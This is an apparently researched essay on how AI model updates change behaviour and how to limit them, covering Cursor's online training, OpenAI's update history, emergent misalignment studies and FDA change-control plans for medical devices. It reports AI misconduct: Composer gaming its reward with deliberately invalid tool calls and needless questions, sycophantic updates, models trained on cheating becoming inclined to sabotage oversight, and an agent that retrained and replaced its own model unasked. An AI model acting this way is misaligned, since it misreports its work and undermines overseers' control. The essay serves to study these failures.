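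OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. It now publishes dated notes on even quite minor changes, such as a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut down on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…". However, its notes on the style updates of January, February and March 2026 list improvements but no limitations. It gave more detail on an October 2025 update to GPT-5, publishing safety results for the new version beside those for the 15 August version, so outsiders could see the size and direction of the change on each test. This is close to what a step limit would need, but OpenAI published the comparison after the update had gone live and set no limit on the change.

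Automatic monitoring has caught at least one bad update. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers, but its monitoring tools detected that its filters were flagging more content.

OpenAI took longer to correct another mistake. On 10 January 2026 it reduced the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced the reasoning time on the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought, and didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. This change was a step even though the model's weights were not updated, because thinking time can alter how well a model does on hard problems.

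GPT-5's behaviour can also change through its router, which chooses the model that answers each question. At launch, OpenAI said the router was continuously trained on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. The same question may therefore go to a different model a month later, even if the company has frozen every model behind the router.

OpenAI has also developed ways to look for problems that nobody has written a test for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers took real conversations from an existing model and had a candidate model write new responses. They then searched these responses for unexpected misbehaviour and estimated how common it would be after release. They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, but made the predictions before seeing the outcome only for GPT-5.4. The estimates were informative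 and better than those from conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Realistically simulating the tools a model uses remains difficult.

AI judges now also review live conversations after release. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. A worsening mood is therefore a useful sign of many faults but a weak sign of flattery, which tends to please people. The judges also found some problems that users seemed not to notice, and catching a repeat of April 2025 would require that kind of detection.

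### Cursor's training loop

Cursor has gone further than OpenAI in learning from use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains this model on the suggestions that people accept and reject. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day.

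In Cursor's simplified example of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the edit and further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

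The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The acceptance rate therefore rose almost entirely because the model dropped suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

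By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version.
2. It converts their reactions into rewards. One sign of a good edit is that it stays in the code, and one sign of a bad one is that the user sends a dissatisfied reply.
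3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the change.
4. It runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, meaning things that the new version does worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies and the model responded 10.3 per cent faster.

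This is close to CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. The main difference is that Cursor still freezes and tests each version before releasing it. So there are still distinct generations, but one may last only five hours. Cursor names some versions, such as Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Both build on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

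Cursor's training method makes it harder to spend long testing each version. The update to Tab rests on the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. In its basic form it is ∇*J* = E[*R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)], where *J* is the average reward, *R* the reward for a particular action and π(*a* | *s*) the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The average E must be taken over actions by the model that Cursor is about to update. After one update, the old data come from a different model, so the company has to release the new version to get fresh data. Jackson and colleagues say that training Composer on older data would raise the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

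A two-week full test would span about 67 cycles. A practical rule would have to allow many small updates within a tested range and require the full test when the model reached the edge of that range.

### When the model exploited its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to score well without doing better work. One involved the tool calls it makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

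The other exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because programmers often want a model to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. The reward did nothing to discourage asking too many questions, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The tests before each release evidently had not stopped the decline, perhaps because each version asked only slightly more questions than the last.

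Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each exploit becomes a bug report. The argument has some force for code, because a programmer eventually finds out whether the program works. But it holds only if users can recognise a bad result and the company records their reaction. In the GPT-4o trial, users rewarded the fault. Code can also have faults that users don't notice for a long time, such as a security hole, and an edit with such a fault may stay in the code as long as a sound one.

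Cursor expects to get fewer reactions from users as Composer takes on longer tasks and they check in only every few hours, but it expects each reaction to be to a finished piece of work. The company is also exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations. This would be closer to Chan's scenario, in which every large company has its own constantly changing model, and each version would have fewer users to notice a problem.

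### Slow drift: the goblins

A habit can also spread over many releases without any one of them looking alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increasingly frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent, but the company saw no great cause for concern. It investigated again after a larger rise with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had given higher scores to answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked.

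The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. Some of the model's outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later training data, so each round of training could reinforce the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more. So the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them unless they were relevant. The public learned of this instruction from a Wired report before OpenAI gave its explanation, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

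The mentions of goblins were harmless, but a reward for one narrow style had changed the model's behaviour in settings where OpenAI never applied that reward. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare the case to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. If a more dangerous habit spread the same way, there might be no conspicuous word to search for.

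### Are small updates easier to reverse?

Software companies often prefer small, frequent releases because undoing a small change loses less and there are fewer possible causes when something breaks. The table shows what led the company to re-examine its update in each case and how long the problem lasted.

| Change | What led to a second look | Time live |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Complaints and two days of monitoring | About 5 days |
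| GPT-4o, March 2025 | The worse update that followed it | Probably over 4 months |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Automatic count of flagged content | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January 2026 | Not stated | 25 days |
| Composer's needless questions | Monitoring of how often it made edits | Not stated |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Complaints and reports from staff | At least 5 months |

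The March version of GPT-4o supports the case for small updates. OpenAI had combined improvements in mathematics and coding with a more flattering manner in one release, so it could not withdraw one without the other. If it had released them separately, it could have kept the improvements and removed the flattery.

Small updates help less if nobody measures the right thing. The thinking-time error affected a single setting and was probably about the easiest change in the table to reverse, yet it lasted five times as long as the April version of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the April version quickly because its fault was so obvious. A subtler update with the same tendency might have stayed in place, as the March one did. In these cases, most of the delay came from noticing a problem or deciding to act on it, and much less came from restoring the old version.

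Frequent updates can make a problem harder to notice, because small changes add up quickly. If each new version of Composer made edits 1 per cent less often than the one before, and a new version came out every five hours, the rate would fall by 29 per cent in a week. Cursor could catch such a decline by comparing new versions with its named releases. To restore a version from before the decline began, the company would also have to keep enough old ones. Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits and report correcting the reward in both cases, not restoring an earlier version. That fixes the cause, but the model may need several more rounds of training to lose the habit.

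Restoring old weights doesn't undo everything. Memories that ChatGPT saved during those five days in April would stay in users' accounts after a rollback unless someone deleted them, and OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse. Outputs from a faulty model can also remain in the training data for later models, as the goblins did. In that case the company has to clean the data as well as replace the model.

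Users may also want the faulty version back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some people found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. About a week later, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026, six months after releasing a replacement it had measured as far less sycophantic.

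## Experiments in which small updates changed behaviour widely

The goblins spread through OpenAI's models over several months and several rounds of training. Researchers have produced much broader changes with a few thousand training examples, and sometimes with no training. A limit on the size of an update protects people only if small updates have small effects, and these experiments give many reasons to doubt that they do.

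### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

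Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flaws in the answers, but the users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. It seems to have mattered that the insecure code went to people who trusted the answers.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better measure of how far the misalignment had spread.

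*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained to give bad advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance. One model that had learned to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning could also cause the effect, even though it gives the model only a score for each answer. Realistic data did less harm. Text written by people made a model broadly misaligned only if the model was slightly misaligned to begin with or became slightly incoherent. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, somewhat as Composer did, became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

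Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment on four models and scored their answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code and stayed at 94 after training on secure code. Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 93 to 61 after training on insecure code. It also fell to 82 after training on secure code, so the security flaws may not have caused about a third of its decline. None of the four models scored detectably lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the test used only 228 questions and could have missed a drop of two or three points.

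### The effect can start late

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 downloadable models on the insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The two that did so both times had more than 200 billion weights each, and the effect generally grew with size, so the low count may not apply to the largest commercial models.

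Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training, which took about 43 weight updates of 128 examples each. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was about as well aligned as its counterpart trained on secure code for the first eight updates, or roughly 1,000 examples. By then it had learned 93 per cent of the task in one run and all of it in the other. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance.

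OpenAI's customers can't stop training early in this way, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, to 3 per cent of the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Early stopping worked less well when the models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and early stopping couldn't prevent this in any of them without losing more than a tenth of what the model had learned. This is partly unsurprising, because the test asked about harm and safety and the training data taught the models to be careless about both.

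*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the damage from a long series of updates to start late, which makes the first few updates a poor guide to the rest. Early in fine-tuning, the updates can be almost at right angles to the directions in weight space that affect safety, so they appear harmless. The path then curves towards those directions, and the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If it grew exactly that fast, ten equal updates would do 10,000 times as much damage as the first one, and the tenth alone would do 3,439 times as much (10⁴ − 9⁴). A rule that approved each update because the previous one had done no harm would give little warning.

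### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, which suggests that a provider could easily undo a bad update. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can answer the usual test questions acceptably and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3 per cent when the instructions also asked for each answer as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers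 to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on harmless data greatly reduces misaligned answers but does not eliminate them. After 10,000 harmless examples, a model that had learned from insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times as often as without it. The 2025 control, which used legitimate requests for insecure code, also seems less harmless now. GPT-4.1 trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but did so 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

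### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a customer can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on common, harmless datasets, though less than harmful data would.

Models still have this weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small downloadable models on harmless data in up to five fields, using the same recipe and one pass through the data each time. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the original refusal rate and the change in percentage points.

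| Model | Original rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but some are very large. Training on code lowered refusals by 64.5 points in one model and by 0.3 in another. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the training recipe or the subject, so a regulator could not write a list of safe topics for fine-tuning.

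These updates can also use very little data. In one set-up in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a model complied with 83 per cent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. Picking the 100 examples that conflicted least with its safety training reduced this to 54 per cent.

Seth and colleagues also describe a model that they fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusals on a general safety benchmark fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. The fair-lending percentages all fit a set of just 24 prompts, so refusals probably fell from two to none. Biased answers probably rose from 16 to 23, which is stronger evidence.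 The original model already did badly on these prompts, and the general safety score did not show this or how much worse the model became.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Overall, medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

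### Agents that change themselves

In all these experiments, somebody decided to fine-tune a model. Some agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, also alter themselves as they work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call it misevolution when this has harmful results. They tested four parts of an agent separately:

- Weights. Every model that trained on tasks of its own making became less safe. When the researchers followed two models that invented and solved their own coding problems, safety declined gradually over 200 training updates. After similar self-training, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.
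- Memory. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of software tasks and saved notes on the strategies that had worked. Without the notes it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With them it refused 54.4 per cent.
- Tools. Agents wrote a small program for one task and could reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of these attempts were unsafe. When agents had to decide whether to adopt public software with hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of it.
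- Workflow. An automatic system rearranged the calls to a fixed model to get better results on programming tasks. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new workflow generated three answers and chose among them, and it sometimes preferred a harmful answer because it was more detailed.

The tool results are the weakest evidence of drift because they include no measurements from before the agent adapted. An agent that had never adapted might write equally insecure programs. The memory and workflow results are more troubling for a step limit, since refusals fell sharply while the weights stayed the same.

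Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had started to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Telling an agent to treat its memories as reference material helps, but it raised the coding agent's refusals only from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

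*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced its own underlying model without being asked.

### Updates that leave safety intact

The most encouraging results come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning of this kind, but rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers.

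Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays the same on average if success at the task is statistically independent of safety across the kinds of answer a model might give. This condition is plausible for arithmetic, but it fails when the reward favours something harmful, as in OpenAI's experiments with bad advice.

Some of their results were worse than the average. A 32-billion-weight model that they trained on mathematics gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of the largest set of prompts before training and 15.7 per cent after, a rise too large to put down to chance. The self-taught coding models in Shao's experiments also learned from problems with checkable answers, and all became less safe. Training with checkable rewards looks much safer than training a model to copy examples, but a provider would still need to test each new version.

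Other researchers try to protect safety during fine-tuning or repair it afterwards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods that help a network keep old skills while it learns new ones. In the SafeTune experiments, one repair raised the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-3B after training on code, the worst-affected model in the table, from 13.6 to 99.1 per cent. The original rate was only 78.1 per cent. A higher rate isn't always an improvement, because a model can score well by refusing too much.

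The loan model shows that such a score can be misleading. After repairs, its general refusal rate was 97.5 per cent, better than before the fine-tuning, but 83.3 per cent of its answers to the fair-lending prompts were still biased, compared with 66.7 per cent originally. A repair is also another step that needs its own test, since one method that Seth and colleagues tried cut a model's score on school mathematics to zero.

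### Measuring the distance between two versions

Compute is the easiest measure of an update's size, but even a compute trigger far more sensitive than Anthropic's old fourfold rule would miss a change made with a hundred examples or a file of saved notes.

Another option is to measure how far the weights have moved. This correctly treats a long training run as a bigger change than a short one, but it ignores direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) finds that safety declines as the weights accumulate movement in particular dangerous directions. Two updates that move the weights equally far could therefore have very different effects. The distance is also zero for any change in memory or workflow, because the weights stay the same.

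A more promising approach compares the outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*y*) is the old model's probability of giving the answer *y* to some prompt and *Q*(*y*) is the new model's, then

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × ln[*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words, take each answer, work out how many times likelier it was under the old model, take the logarithm, and average the results according to how often the old model gave each answer. If a model used to refuse a request 90 per cent of the time and now refuses it 50 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the two models behave identically. Swapping the models gives a different number, here 0.51, so a rule has to specify the order.

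Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which measure best predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Their main comparison used a small network that could recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

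| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 96% |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 93% |
| Average shift in probabilities | 80% |
| Distance in weights (three versions) | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activity (two versions) | 52–55% |

Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the divergence only on the new task, so they didn't have to list everything the network might forget. They also designed training data to teach the task with the smallest possible divergence, and the network then forgot less than with any other method. This is good evidence that divergence is more than a by-product. It also suggests that reinforcement learning tends to preserve old skills because the model learns from answers it was already fairly likely to give.

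The relationship is weaker in language models. In Shenfeld's experiments with them, divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, or about 27 per cent of the variation, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models. More importantly for a step limit, they measured the loss of skills such as general knowledge and programming but did not measure refusals, and a model can stop refusing to help with a crime without losing any skills.

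For safety, the choice of prompts probably matters more than the choice of formula. Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. Training on insecure code shifted the distribution of their answers by an average of 2.03 bits (KL divergence with logarithms to base 2), compared with 0.57 for secure code, so the more dangerous update showed up even on questions far from the training task. *DataShield* (2026) compares updated models with the original on harmful prompts and finds that they stay very close to it after training on low-risk examples. Any threshold would still need to be set carefully, because four unmodified models differed from one another by an average of just 0.19 bits, and a limit based on that would also have stopped the training on secure code.

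Changes in test scores are the easiest to interpret because the tests measure something people care about, but they miss anything the tests leave out. After medical fine-tuning, one Llama model in the SafeTune experiments had the same score on medical questions, but its refusals on one safety benchmark fell by 29.5 points. Even tests of apparently similar things can give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which a model became less truthful, more broadly misaligned, or both, and only five of these showed both changes.

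### Why an average cannot rule out a rare danger

Suppose an update changes a model's behaviour on only one prompt in 10,000, which the old model always refused and the new one always complies with. The probability of refusal changes by 1 on that prompt and by 0 on the others, so the average change over all prompts is 0.0001. A harmless shift of 0.01 percentage points on every prompt would give the same average.

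KL divergence gives more weight to a reversal, but often not enough. If the chance of refusal on the affected prompt drops from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, the divergence there is about 6.9, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. If the new model had no chance of refusing, the divergence would be infinite, but evaluators would discover this only if they tried that prompt. Cho and colleagues prove a stricter kind of bound, in which the change in safety on any prompt can't exceed the square root of a related measure of divergence on that prompt. If the measure is 0.01, the chance of a safe answer can change by at most 10 percentage points. To rely on this bound, someone would have to check the measure for every prompt that matters.

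Random testing is a slow way to find a reversal that affects one prompt in 10,000. A test with 10,000 random prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and evaluators need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Users would encounter it much sooner, since a fault this rare would appear 40,000 times a day at the 400 million daily requests that Cursor's Tab model handled.

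Evaluators are much more likely to find reversed prompts if they know which subject to test. Suppose the reversed prompts are all about biological weapons and make up a tenth of the prompts on that subject. Then 30 random prompts about biological weapons have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one reversed prompt. A step limit could therefore set a separate maximum change for each dangerous subject. Such a limit would not have caught the model with the poisonous fish recipes, because nobody would think to ask about a fishing trip without having seen the training data.

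## Medical devices approved to keep changing

A separate limit for each dangerous subject works only if someone has written down, before the update, what may change and which tests the new version must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews documents like this for medical devices that use AI. It used to authorise only locked algorithms, which stay the same after they go on sale, and manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The plan works as a step limit with legal force, because a significant change outside it usually has to wait for the FDA's decision.

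### The law and the current guidance

The FDA proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, with a provision now in the U.S. Code as *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. The provision covers all devices, with or without AI. The FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't make up for a weak product by promising to improve it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device stops working as intended.

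Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the older device has changed under a plan, Congress allows only the version that the FDA authorised before those changes to serve as the predicate. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a changed version becomes eligible once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

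That guidance is not binding, and the FDA has since reissued it. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). It recommends the same three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

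### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, recommends keeping the list short and specific. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the device on more data of the same kind, let it accept the same type of signal from a new source, or adapt it to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The manufacturer should state whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will apply to every copy of the device or only some.

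The plan can therefore cover a device that learns automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Because automatic changes are more complex to review, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far those changes can go.

For each change, the modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update. It sets the criteria for passing before anyone has seen a result. The FDA also recommends a table that links each planned change to its own methods, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test.

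In the impact assessment, the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks. It compares the device with each change against the device with no changes, then considers the combined effect of all the changes. Checking the combined effect could have helped OpenAI with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked beneficial alone.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that neither American nor European regulators specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how much decline is acceptable. The manufacturer proposes both, and the FDA's reviewers decide whether they are good enough for that device.

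### What still needs a new application

A manufacturer must check whether the plan lists each significant change and whether the change followed the protocol. If a change fails either test, the manufacturer will probably need a new application.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers in real time, using a drug that makes them visible. The plan allows the manufacturer to speed up the software as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains it and makes it 20 per cent faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original's, so it can release the update. If it then wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention doses and a new dose could affect safety.

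A change that fails its tests is also outside the plan, even if the plan lists it. If the manufacturer releases it anyway, the changed device is generally adulterated and misbranded under the law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court order to stop sales.

Plans cover only changes that the manufacturer could foresee when it applied, and makers of innovative devices often can't foresee how their devices will change, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes in discussing an EU proposal for similar plans. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* emphasises that an accepted plan also gives no general permission for autonomous learning or for swapping in any new model.

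### An authorised device: Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the first version when some of this information is missing.

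*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for Imvaria, the manufacturer. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the device correctly identifies, rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent, or from 34 to 37 of the 83 patients with the disease. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly rules out, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 per cent. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

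The plan required a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The new version does not have to be better. The starting assumption is that *d* ≤ −ε, where *d* is the new version's true score minus the old one's and ε is the margin. The new version passes only if the data are strong enough to reject it. In practice, the lower end of the confidence interval for *d* must be above −ε. For Fibresolve's sensitivity, the margin was 10 percentage points and the interval ran from −1.2 to +9.1, so the second version passed easily.

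A margin of 10 points is wide for a device with a sensitivity of 41 per cent. In a large enough trial, a version with a sensitivity of 32 per cent would pass, although it would miss more than a fifth of the patients the original identified. The plan limits the decline with fixed minimums, requiring a sensitivity above 30 per cent and a specificity above 80 per cent.

Imvaria trained the new version of Fibresolve, froze it and tested it, as it would have done without a plan, but Imvaria did not have to submit another application. Fibresolve doesn't learn from the patients it is used on.

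### How many devices learn in use

Most AI devices are equally static. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 of them, and Afdideh and colleagues describe those on the market as "generally locked" but don't say how many are exceptions. So manufacturers have sold few devices that learn in use, although the FDA already has rules for them, and there is little experience to show whether the plans would keep such devices safe.

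### How acceptable updates add up to an unacceptable device

Drug researchers have long known that treatments can get steadily worse over a series of non-inferiority tests, even if every new drug passes. They call this bio-creep. It can happen because a new drug may pass despite being slightly worse than the current standard, and then become the standard for the next drug.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a device identifies 90 per cent of cases and each update may be 1 point worse than the version before it. After 20 updates the device may identify only 70 per cent, although no update broke the rule. If the manufacturer compares every update with the original instead, the total loss can never exceed 1 point, however many updates there are. (This assumes that the tests give the right answer.)

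Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how this might happen with AI devices. They think the risk is greater than with drugs because software is quick to change and because a manufacturer can see how one version did before proposing the next. The manufacturer need not intend any harm. It might want a cheaper device that uses fewer measurements, or it might have trained the new version on unrepresentative patients. Some manufacturers have also changed drugs and devices mainly to extend a patent or to make comparison harder for competitors.

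The simulated devices sorted patients into those with and without a disease. In the policies that tested updates, a new version had to be better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- Keep the first version and approve nothing else.
- Approve every update.
- Test each update against the first version.
- Test each update against the latest approved version.
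- Test each update against every approved version, with a limit on the expected number of mistaken approvals.
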